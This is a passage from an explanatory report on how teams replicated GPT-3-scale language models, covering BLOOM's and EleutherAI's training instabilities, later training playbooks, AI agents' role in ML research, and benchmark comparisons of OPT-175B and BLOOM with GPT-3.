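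After several months, Le Scao and colleagues still had no stable run, and Hugging Face calls the attempt a complete failure. Some runs diverged after a sudden spike in the loss, while in others the loss drifted upward without a spike. Halving the learning rate to 0.00003 helped until a huge spike at about update 11,500, which took another 2,000 updates to subside. Going back to a checkpoint and skipping the next stretch of text sometimes worked. Changing the random seed, which determines the order of the text, usually moved the problem elsewhere. They also tried other values for gradient clipping and for Adam's constants, and neither helped. Meta's team thought that tighter clipping had made its own run more stable, so a remedy recorded by one group may not work for another.

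The engineers made more progress with the random numbers that fill the network before training. Megatron-LM, the Nvidia software they used, drew these numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02 by default. When a layer multiplies a token's values by a matrix of such numbers, each result is a sum of as many random terms as the network is wide. The typical size of the values therefore changes by a factor of:

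standard deviation × √width

The default gives 0.02 × √1,536 ≈ 0.78 for a small version of BLOOM with a width of 1,536, and 0.02 × √11,600 ≈ 2.15 for the 104-billion-parameter model. It therefore slightly shrinks the values in the small network but more than doubles them in the wider one, where overflow becomes more likely.

The runs never got beyond the first few thousand updates until the team noticed this, according to Bekman and Foreman (2024) in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*. Stas Bekman was one of BLOOM's engineers. The team reduced the standard deviation to 0.006 with a formula from a 2019 paper. For BLOOM, it took a formula from Microsoft and Nvidia's paper on a 530-billion-parameter model, which gives a slightly smaller value:

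√(1 ÷ (3 × width)) = √(1 ÷ (3 × 14,336)) ≈ 0.0048

With this formula, the factor is 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58, whatever the width. Bekman and Foreman consider the setting one of the crucial reasons for BLOOM's stability. The 2019 formula was public before the trials began, so nobody had withheld the remedy, but BigScience learned only from a failed run that it needed one.

The team also blamed the narrow range of FP16, the number format that caused problems for Meta. FP16 can store the result of 250 × 250 but not 260 × 260. Bfloat16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, while FP16 uses 5. This gives bfloat16 about the same range as an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number but leaves fewer bits for precision than FP16 has, so adding 1 to 256 in bfloat16 gives 256.

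Such rounding would spoil the long sums of small gradients that training requires. In January 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, a Microsoft engineer, wrote a program for BigScience that stores individual results in bfloat16 but adds up the gradients in 32 bits. BigScience could not have used bfloat16 in the 104-billion-parameter trials because it ran them on V100s, the GPUs OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which don't support the format. It completed five smaller versions of BLOOM in FP16, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters, so FP16 seems to become a serious problem only in larger models.

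Another remedy came from the open-source library bitsandbytes, which includes an extra normalization layer. The layer rescales a token's values to a standard average and spread as soon as the network has converted the token into numbers. Adding it made the 104-billion-parameter model much more stable. BigScience kept the layer in BLOOM even though its own tests showed some loss of performance. Le Scao and colleagues later suspected that bfloat16 might have made the layer unnecessary.

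BigScience also cleaned its training text before the main run. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists FP16 and text full of "garbage" as the main suspects. But the team changed the text, the number format and the extra layer together, and never trained BLOOM with one of the changes left out. Much like the laser builders Collins studied, it had found a combination that worked but had not learned which parts were necessary.

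### BLOOM's main run

The two months before the main run were the hardest part of the project. BigScience's grant had a time limit, the engineers got access to the A100s only at the last moment, and their newly written bfloat16 program still had bugs. When they started using 48 machines at once, the software froze because of faults that testing on a few machines would not have revealed. They stopped the freezes by making each GPU finish one operation before launching the next, and by dividing the parameters into smaller groups for the update algorithm.

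BLOOM trained for about three and a half months, from March to July 2022, on 384 A100 GPUs, with 32 more in reserve. The run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The loss spiked only once and recovered within 200 updates.

One or two GPUs failed every week throughout the run. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost about an hour and a half of training on average, and even two a week wasted less than 2 percent of the time. Training also stopped for 5 to 10 hours on several occasions because of full disks or a bug in PyTorch, the underlying machine learning software. Only the person who had started a job on the supercomputer could stop it, so the team built a workaround that allowed colleagues to intervene.

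BLOOM lost less time than OPT-175B. If BigScience's software repeated some calculations to save memory, as Meta's probably did, the total computation was:

8 × 176 billion × 366 billion tokens ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP

At BigScience's best speed of 156 trillion operations per second on each GPU, the training run would have taken about 100 days. The GPU-hours amount to 118 days, so the run achieved roughly 85 percent of its ideal pace, compared with 54 to 61 percent for Meta's run.

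Skill is only one possible reason for the difference. Relative to the number of GPUs in use, Meta replaced machines about three times as often as BigScience lost GPUs. BigScience also kept GPT-3's published learning rate of 0.00006, which Meta had doubled. BigScience had already spent months on a model that failed, while Meta did most of its learning during the real run.

That practice used a lot of compute. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run produced 37 percent of the carbon emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. If emissions are roughly proportional to compute, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much compute as the final run (1 ÷ 0.37). This is close to the factor of three that Cottier had to guess for OpenAI and Meta, although BigScience's total also includes work that had little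 to do with learning to train BLOOM.

### EleutherAI's models

EleutherAI formed in July 2020, less than two months after the GPT-3 paper, with the aim of replicating the model and making the copy public. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They organized everything on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where anyone could read the discussions and join in. Connor Leahy, who had made the flawed copy of GPT-2, worked on the group's first and last models in this series:

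| Model | Parameters | Released | Main training software | Free compute from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 2021 | Mesh TensorFlow | Google |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2021 | Mesh Transformer JAX | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | CoreWeave |

EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest publicly available English model of their type when they came out, except for one larger model that performed poorly. EleutherAI built up its experience in steps. GPT-NeoX-20B has almost the same design as GPT-J, including running two parts of each layer at the same time, which had made training about 15 percent faster.

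EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B after a year of technical trouble, "aggressively boring debugging" and shipping delays caused by the chip shortage. The final run used 96 A100s.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, borrowed settings from the GPT-3 paper, but OpenAI had not trained a 20-billion-parameter model. They therefore picked a learning rate between GPT-3's 0.0001 for 13 billion parameters and 0.00006 for 175 billion. The rate printed in their paper is 0.0000097, which is lower than both. The intended value was almost certainly 0.000097. Anyone who copied the printed number would train the model at a tenth of the proper rate, and might well conclude that they lacked some unpublished know-how.

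Black and colleagues report several weaknesses in their run. They had changed the model's design, the training text and the way text is split into tokens, so they thought the borrowed settings were almost certainly no longer ideal and "potentially never were". A programming mistake gave each layer two separate normalization steps instead of the shared one they had intended. They noticed too late to restart training, but later tests on small models suggested that the mistake had done no harm. They could not explain why the model did so badly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

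### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

Cottier counts EleutherAI's project as a failed replication because the group set out to build a 175-billion-parameter model and never did. One participant blamed the failure on a lack of will, leadership and need.

The hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B was too small for the original goal. At the speed the group reached on its 96 GPUs, GPT-3's computation would have taken:

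3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (96 × 117 × 10¹²) ≈ 28 million seconds ≈ 324 days

GPT-NeoX-20B needed 58 days of training at the same speed by the standard rule for estimating compute, or 96 days by Cottier's higher estimate. The volunteers would have needed about 345 GPUs to train a copy of GPT-3 in 90 days, close to the 384 that BigScience had.

The participant's explanation also has support from Phang and colleagues, who report that volunteers often lost interest in a project, delivered their work late or never finished it. A year-long run would have been very hard for such a group. The need for such a run also declined after Meta announced OPT-175B, three months after EleutherAI released its model, and BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed two months later. Two of GPT-NeoX-20B's developers, Stella Biderman and Jonathan Tow, were major contributors to BLOOM, so some EleutherAI members did help produce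 a public model of GPT-3's size. But these models came too late to explain why the group had not reached that size by February 2022.

A shortage of chips best explains why EleutherAI never attempted the full-size run. Skill may have been a further obstacle, since Sid Black, the model's main developer, came to think that the group might well have failed even with more GPUs. Cottier's label is a fair description of the outcome, but without a full-size run, the case provides little evidence about whether the volunteers could have trained the model.

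### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Both groups depended on two free software packages, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, to divide a network among GPUs. These packages contain solutions that skilled engineers worked out for their own large models, and other people can use those solutions without rediscovering them.

Megatron-LM's method of splitting a layer is a good example. Part of each layer multiplies the incoming values, X, by a matrix A, applies the function GELU to the results, and multiplies them by a second matrix, B:

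output = GELU(X × A) × B

Megatron-LM gives each GPU some of A's columns, so every GPU has complete results for its own columns and can apply GELU without waiting for the others. If each GPU held some of A's rows, it could calculate only part of every sum, and the GPUs would have to exchange these partial sums before applying GELU, because GELU(a + b) is different from GELU(a) + GELU(b). Megatron-LM splits B by rows, and the GPUs add their results together only once, at the end.

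DeepSpeed places different layers on different GPUs. To keep them all busy, it cuts each batch of text into smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and passes these through the layers like items on an assembly line. Some GPUs still have nothing to do while the line fills and empties:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (micro-batches + stages − 1)

DeepSpeed also saves memory. Training requires storing several extra numbers for every parameter, including Adam's running averages. BLOOM's parameters took up 329 gigabytes, but a full checkpoint, which included these extra numbers, took up 2.3 terabytes. Normally every copy of the model would store all of the extra numbers, but DeepSpeed divides them among the copies.

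An engineer can use all this without being able to invent it, but still has to decide how. BigScience's 13-billion-parameter trial split the model into four stages, and the engineers had tuned it with 128 micro-batches, so the GPUs were idle for 3 ÷ 131, or about 2 percent, of the time. In August, when the supercomputer was quiet during the French holidays, they used 512 GPUs. More copies of the model now had to share the same batch, so each got only 16 micro-batches, and the idle share rose to 3 ÷ 19, or about 16 percent. Training was still faster overall, but much of the extra hardware was wasted.

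BLOOM's large vocabulary caused a different problem. The table that converts tokens into numbers needed 7.2 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary layer. With the software's default arrangement, the GPUs at both ends of the pipeline would have filled up while about 95 percent of the others had memory to spare. The engineers therefore configured the software to count the table as a separate layer.

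The packages also had faults. BigScience had to write its own automatic tests because Megatron-LM had none, and the default scale for the initial weights had helped to ruin the early 104-billion-parameter runs. Black and colleagues had to find the most efficient way to divide their network by trial and error on their own hardware. They also wanted to compare their model with Megatron-11B, which another team had trained and published, but the code released with it did not work and they never got the model running. Published software can therefore save a newcomer a great deal of work, but only if somebody maintains it.

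### Documents and people

The two groups got their knowledge from partly different places:

| What they needed | BigScience's source | EleutherAI's source |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | GPT-3 paper | GPT-3 paper, adjusted for size |
| Scale of initial weights | Published formulas, after failed runs | One of the same formulas, for most layers |
| Changes to GPT-3's design | Published methods and its own trials | Mostly GPT-J, its own earlier model |
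| Dividing the network | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, with their developers' help | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, with its own tests |
| Keeping the machines running | Jean Zay's administrators | CoreWeave's staff |

BigScience relied much more on direct contact with experts. According to Hugging Face, the most important part of the technology behind BLOOM was the people and companies who shared their expertise. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers spent many weeks on the project and gave practical advice before and during training. Nvidia's Megatron-LM team answered many questions, and PyTorch's developers fixed bugs. This help was specific and lasted for months, although public thanks tend to be generous. It resembles the personal contact that Collins found essential among the laser builders.

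Not all of this help was tacit know-how. After training their 530-billion-parameter model, the Nvidia and Microsoft teams warned BigScience against FP16, which is advice that fits in one sentence. Ruwase's bfloat16 work took skill, but it produced code that anyone could copy. The advice given during training is a better candidate for tacit know-how, because it depended on what was happening at the time. Bekman and Foreman write that people develop an intuition for loss curves by studying many of them. The two try to pass this intuition on through annotated examples, but admit that they often recognize a pattern and know a remedy without understanding the cause.

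EleutherAI's members have not described any comparable help in training GPT-NeoX-20B. In their paper, they thank CoreWeave's staff for the computing and several outside researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, for comments on drafts. Documents, public software and about a year and a half of work, beginning with smaller models, were evidently enough to produce a 20-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether these would have been enough for 175 billion parameters, because BigScience, which reached that size, had full-time engineers and four times as many GPUs as well as the experts' advice.

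## How much training know-how has been written down since 2023

Few teams had publicly described their mistakes when Meta released its logbook in 2022. Several have since done so, and some have written manuals for newcomers. Hugging Face's free guide to dividing training among GPUs draws on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. If written guidance can replace experience, later teams should have avoided most of the troubles that delayed Meta and BigScience.

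Three recent projects have described their training in detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on personal devices. Marin, an open research project from Stanford, published a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, have given talks about their AuroraGPT models. The compute figures below come from the usual rule.

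| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Training text | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 384 H100 GPUs | 3 billion | 11 trillion tokens | 0.6 |
| Marin 32B | Google TPUs | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion tokens | 3.9 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 3,072 Intel GPUs | 2 billion | 7.8 trillion tokens | 0.3 |

Training teams can be very small. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept Marin's run going on most days while working mainly on other projects. Google supplied the chips and has an interest in making them look easy to use, but Meta had five engineers on OPT-175B.

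### Broken machines

Engineers have automated almost all handling of hardware failures. Meta's team restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times. By 2024 the company was training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, lists 419 failures during that 54-day run, about one every three hours, and reports that 99 percent of recoveries were automatic.

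The hardware had not become much more reliable. The number of GPU-days per failure was roughly:

Llama 3: 16,000 × 54 ÷ 419 ≈ 2,060

BLOOM: 384 × 7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1,790

OPT-175B: 992 × 63 ÷ 105 ≈ 600

The BLOOM figure is based on an assumed 1.5 GPU failures a week, and the OPT figure includes all 105 estimated restarts. The teams did not count exactly the same events, but Llama 3 and BLOOM seem to have had about the same failure rate per GPU. Meta used about 40 times as many GPUs, so it could hardly have handled these failures without automation.

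Argonne's version of the restart software is free to download. For a run on 512 machines, it reserves 522 and keeps 10 as spares. One evening in May 2026, a run stopped producing output after 37 updates, with no error message. After 30 minutes without output, the software ended the job, picked a likely faulty machine to replace and started a second attempt four seconds later. It only checks whether the program has printed anything recently, which is crude, but it does work that engineers used to be on call to do.

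### Faults that small tests missed

Hugging Face had tested SmolLM3's design on runs of 100 billion tokens, yet four faults appeared only in the full run. Training slowed sharply within hours of the launch. The slowdowns coincided with slow disk reads, which occurred because a shared storage system was removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to make room for other files. The engineers copied the data to every machine, but the slowdowns continued. They could reproduce the problem on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. The remaining difference from the tests was the planned number of updates, 3.2 million instead of 32,000. The program that supplied the text was building an index that grew with this number, so the team replaced the program with one it had used for an earlier model, SmolLM2.

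The replacement made the loss noisier. This reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years before, and they soon found that long documents were filling whole batches. A newcomer looking at the same loss curve would not have had that earlier experience to help explain it.

The last fault was the most expensive. After a trillion tokens, SmolLM3's loss looked fine, but it was doing worse on benchmarks than SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, had at the same stage. SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism, which divides matrices between GPUs, and SmolLM2 had not, so the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The version with it did worse because both GPUs holding a divided matrix had used the same random seed, so their halves started with correlated values. The engineers found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, fixed it with a small code change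 and restarted the run.

The procedure behind this diagnosis, changing one thing at a time and comparing, is easy to write down. But the diagnosis also depended on saved results from SmolLM2. Hugging Face advises teams without such a model to ask other developers for their intermediate checkpoints.

Argonne had an even less visible fault. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, describe a model whose loss fell normally for more than 17,000 updates while its score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, stayed at about 27 percent, close to chance. The software stored the main copy of the parameters in bfloat16. Near 1, that format can represent only numbers about 0.008 apart, and a typical update was 0.000016:

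1 + 0.000016 = 1, after rounding

The normalization layers' parameters never changed because they start at exactly 1, where the number format is too coarse to record small updates. Most other parameters could still learn because they start much closer to zero, where the format is finer. Storing the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits solved the problem. BigScience had dealt with a closely related rounding error in January 2022, and its solution was public, but Argonne's engineers still had to discover that one of their own settings had brought the problem back.

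A second Argonne bug affected only the reported loss. An untrained model should assign roughly equal probability to each of its 256,128 possible tokens, so its loss should be about ln(256,128) ≈ 12.45. After a change to the public software that the team had adapted, the program reported 1.07, a twelfth of the true value. The engineers noticed immediately because they repeat a 50-update test after every such change and require identical results. They had incorporated 46 sets of changes in seven weeks.

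Benchmarks can miss faults too. While fine-tuning SmolLM3, Hugging Face accidentally removed from every training example the instructions on what character the model should adopt. The engineers discovered this when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and it did not. Correcting the data did not change the benchmark scores.

### Loss spikes after 2022

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more loss spikes than its earlier 8-billion-parameter one. Because the project works in public, outsiders could comment on the curves. Some said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Experienced people evidently have intuitions about loss curves, but they do not always agree.

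The team cut the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. Marin recorded in its working notes that unusually large updates always came before the spikes, so the engineers also limited updates that were far above the recent average. They added a rule for skipping the worst updates, modeled on one in the open OLMo models, after a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini. These measures may have softened the spikes but didn't end them. After 80,000 updates the run became unstable. Rebuilding the update algorithm's running averages helped for a few thousand updates, and a different algorithm, Muon, soon failed.

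A change to the network finally worked. In the attention operation, each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers, and the network scores how relevant one token is to another:

score = (query · key) ÷ √n

Here n is the length of each list, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the numbers grow during training, the scores can grow without limit. QK-norm rescales both lists so that their numbers have a typical size of 1. Before a further adjustment that the network learns, the score then cannot exceed √n, which is about 11.3 for Marin's network, where n is 128. Marin kept the parameters it had already trained, added QK-norm and continued training. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or about 300 updates, and the spikes disappeared.

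Other developers had recommended QK-norm. Marin's engineers had considered it but admitted to "some hubris" after their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial both trained stably without it. Meta also seems to have trained Llama 3 without it. The machine learning writer Raschka points out that the best comparison available, from OLMo 2, also moved another normalization step, so it does not isolate QK-norm's effect. The remedy had been published, but Marin could not tell from published work whether its own run would need it.

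The project carried some lessons forward. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* records that z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the network's final outputs from growing too large, had helped with instability late in the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the team used it throughout the larger run.

Two data faults then spoiled the last stage of training. The training text contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because the cluster still held an old copy of a dataset that the team had since cleaned. The leaked questions used a different format from the standard test, and the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model instead of benefiting. The method for shuffling the text was also poor. It chose the next passage with this formula:

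position = (a × x + b) mod N

Marin's original shuffle chose the order of passages with a formula. When one of the formula's constants is small, it moves through the dataset in short steps and reads long runs of similar text. Marin replaced both the shuffle and the mathematics data, then repeated the final trillion tokens of training. Its GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent. The finished model averaged 65.2 percent over 19 tests, two points above OLMo 2 32B and three below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B.

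Argonne's attempt at 80 billion parameters went much worse. Foreman reports that three update algorithms, including the widely used AdamW, all failed within 14 updates. The gradients became infinite just before the loss did, while the loss curve was still flat, so watching the curve would have given no warning. A short preliminary test had suggested the safest range of learning rates for mano, the first of the three algorithms to fail.

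Foreman blames bfloat16 arithmetic in a network 9,216 values wide and recommends raising the learning rate more slowly and limiting the gradients. His August 2026 summary still listed the 80-billion-parameter run as failed. Width can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM was 14,336 values wide and trained stably in the same format. Large batches may have contributed. Major computing grants on Argonne's supercomputer favor jobs that use about 2,000 of its machines at once, which pushes teams toward larger batches than are good for the model, while a company with its own cluster can choose a batch size that suits the model.

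### Standard checks and remaining judgment

Compared with the records from 2021 and 2022, the main troubles have changed as follows:

| Trouble | OPT-175B and BLOOM | Accounts from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken machines | Many restarts by hand | Automatic restarts with spare machines |
| Number formats | Overflow in FP16 | Bfloat16 is normal, but rounding can stop learning |
| Loss spikes | Earlier checkpoints, lower learning rates | More preventive methods, with failures in some new setups |
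| Bugs in divided networks | Wasted experiments | Similar bugs, which comparison runs can isolate |
| Behavior at full size | Learned from failed runs | Partly predictable from small runs |

Marin has made the last of these unusually easy to check by publishing its predictions before training starts. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the project's forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. The small runs behind the forecast used 300 times less compute than the model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters and then achieved a lower one. An engineer with such a forecast needs less experience to see that a run is going badly. But the forecast covers only designs the team has tested, and Argonne's frozen parameters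 show that a model can have a plausible loss and still be faulty.

Foreman separates lessons that apply anywhere, such as exact repeat tests, regular benchmarks and spare machines, from those that engineers must relearn for each setup. The latter include the communication settings between chips, the use of automatic code optimization and the stability of update algorithms. Hugging Face found that advice about data does not always transfer either. Published research recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training text, but SmolLM3's test models became noticeably worse in English at that level, so the team used 10 percent.

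The strongest claim for unwritten knowledge comes from Lewis Tunstall, a co-author of the SmolLM3 guide, who says in the abstract for a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The guide calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains one a year. But it also estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. Both can be true if a few experienced people can rely on proven designs and software for the rest. Moonshot AI, for example, based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design. Hugging Face's staff had already worked on several such projects, so their estimate may be too low for beginners.

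Mixture-of-experts models have added new problems, but some of the solutions have spread quickly. Arcee AI balances the load across its experts with adjustable numbers much like those DeepSeek described for V3. It also limits and smooths the adjustments so that tokens don't swing back and forth between experts. Its 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large, completed training on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Argonne's engineers, working with different hardware and software, still list how best to divide experts among machines as an open question.

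Reinforcement learning is also hard to get right. Hugging Face warns that small mistakes in implementing PPO or GRPO can waste days of computation, and recommends using tested software instead of writing one's own. Microsoft AI (2026) credits a robust recipe and better infrastructure with keeping its reinforcement learning runs going for thousands of updates. DeepSeek had managed runs this long by January 2025, well before Microsoft's June 2026 report. Microsoft's resulting model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 75 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Large companies can acquire this skill, but Microsoft's success is weak evidence of how a small group would manage.

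### Whether public guides trail the frontier

One objection is that people publish only what no longer gives them an advantage. The most detailed accounts do cover runs well below frontier scale, which supports this. Marin 32B used about four times GPT-3's compute, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about ten times GPT-3's, and Epoch AI's rough estimate for o1 is more than a hundred times GPT-3's. Argonne's trouble at 80 billion parameters shows that success with small models does not guarantee success with larger ones.

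Private methods may also be more efficient than public ones. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) announced that the company had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. That is around half the compute used to train GPT-3, and Magic puts the cost at about $0.5 million. These are the company's own figures, and its comparison relies largely on how well the models predict text. If the figures are right, a team following the best public recipes would use many times more compute than necessary.

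The gap between public guides and frontier practice may be knowledge that companies withhold rather than tacit know-how. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anything a company can redact must already be written down. The gap is therefore a good reason not to treat public guides as a full account of frontier practice, but it does not show how much of the rest cannot be written down.

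### AI agents as a source of skill

An inexperienced team can now also get help from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents do the company's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often they succeeded without human help:

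| Task | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |
| Research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Research tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | October 2026 | 35%, up from 13% in March |

The first figure is striking because watching a run is the part of training that practitioners most often describe as intuition. If agents can do it in four cases out of five, much of that intuition is no longer confined to people. Agents may still do badly on the difficult cases, since correctly reporting a healthy run also counts as a success, and one missed divergence can outweigh the benefit of many routine checks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so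 better delegation could explain some of the improvement.

Agents succeed much less often at work on serving code than at monitoring, even though programmers have documented serving code extensively. This doesn't fit the idea that machines first learn the skills that people have written down. Serving code also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers efficiently.

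Research judgment remains a weakness of AI agents. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the staff examined. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep using the agents for three months. According to an Anthropic index that relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision.

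These agents work beside experts, on code and records that outsiders do not have. An agent working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, is closer to an outsider's position. METR (2026) found four speedrun records from late 2025 and early 2026 that were credited to both an AI agent and a person. The improvements were real, but the reviewer judged none of them deep. All four agents were specialized systems built by research teams, and four cases are too few to compare with human ideas.

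A later test by METR (2026) tried to estimate the dollar value of such help. Each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, METR estimated that the agents' "expenditure horizon", its measure of how far agents can match human research spending, was between zero and $3,000. On that evidence, agents were still a poor substitute for an experienced optimizer in July 2026. The result may already be out of date, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in November. The speedrun also rewards making an already efficient program faster, whereas a newcomer may find it harder to diagnose a month-long run that is going wrong without obvious signs.

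## Whether the copies of GPT-3 performed as well as the original

If a model has the same size and published design as the original but performs worse, its builders may have lacked some know-how. OPT-175B is the clearest test because Meta set out to copy GPT-3. BLOOM is a less direct test because BigScience built it for 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and English made up only about 30 percent of its training text. In May 2022, Meta described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3, but within a year one researcher had called OPT-175B and BLOOM failures. Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the two models with different versions of GPT-3.

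### Meta's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, using GPT-3's prompts, and compared the results with the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| OPT-175B's result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| About the same as GPT-3's | 10 |
| Worse | 3, including ARC Challenge (school science) and MultiRC (reading comprehension) |
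| Erratic, as were GPT-3's | 3 (CB, BoolQ and WSC) |

The paper names only two of the three tasks on which OPT did worse. It also mentions a task called WiC, on which OPT always did better, but the table's three groups already account for all 16 tasks. OPT may therefore have done worse on only two tasks.

MultiRC scores are poor evidence that Meta's copy was worse than GPT-3, because Zhang and colleagues at Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model through its paid API. The two companies probably tested the model differently. Zhang's team left MultiRC and WiC out of its averages, so the comparison behind Cottier's 2 percent threshold covers 14 tasks.

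Some of those 14 are too small to support such a fine distinction. CB has only 56 test questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

Meta's paper is inconsistent about how OPT compares with GPT-3 when the prompt includes worked examples. A graph caption describes OPT as lagging behind GPT-3, while the text describes their average performance as similar. Meta's results show at most a small deficit. A deficit with examples would matter more than one without them, because learning from a few examples was the main ability that OpenAI had claimed for GPT-3.

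### Which version of GPT-3

In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published an independent comparison of 30 models, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They gave every model the same 16 main tests with the same prompts, usually including five worked examples. They ranked each model by its win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it won across all the tests. OPT-175B was the most accurate open-weight model overall, and BLOOM came near the bottom of the top ten.

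OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did far better than both, winning more than 90 percent of its comparisons. Unlike the GPT-3 of 2020, it had been given instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to carry out requests, and OpenAI had not disclosed its size. OpenAI still offered the original type of model, with 175 billion parameters, as davinci, and HELM lists the two separately.

On one of HELM's reasoning tests, OPT-175B's relative performance depends heavily on which OpenAI model it is compared with. Text-davinci-002 scored 65.1 percent, and the next most accurate text model was OPT-175B with 29.4 percent. OPT-175B therefore trailed the newer OpenAI model by 36 points but beat davinci, the model Meta had tried to copy.

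The overall ranking, which is based on win rates, supports the same conclusion. Le Scao and colleagues' summary of HELM's accuracy results puts BLOOM roughly level with davinci and behind OPT, which implies that OPT was ahead of davinci. This is the best independent evidence that Meta's copy matched the original, though a win rate shows only how often one model beats another, not by how much.

HELM's rankings also depend on how the testers ask the questions. OPT scored 79.1 percent on HellaSwag when Liang and colleagues had it judge each possible ending separately, but only 30.2 percent when they listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam. One change of wording cut BLOOM's score on a question-answering test from about 60 percent to 8.5 percent. On the same test, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 (out of 1) with three sets of worked examples. These are extreme cases, but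 they suggest that a 2 percent threshold is very strict.

Instruction tuning probably also explains why many users thought OPT was much worse than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT did not respond well to direct instructions and tended to write a dialogue beginning with the instruction instead of following it. Anyone used to OpenAI's newer models would have found this frustrating, however good OPT's pretraining was.

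### The case that both copies failed

In February 2023, the researcher Jingfeng Yang argued in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* that OPT-175B and BLOOM had both failed "to some extent". He counted a model as a failure if it was about as large as GPT-3 or larger but did not match the scores in OpenAI's original paper. By this standard, he considered Google's PaLM a success.

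Yang did not apply the standard consistently. By "GPT-3" he mostly meant the later, instruction-tuned versions, and some of his evidence came from users' experience with them. He anticipated the objection that this was unfair and replied that the instruction-tuned versions of OPT and BLOOM were also much worse than OpenAI's. That comparison is fairer, but its result also depends on how well each developer did its post-training, so it cannot show that the pretraining went wrong.

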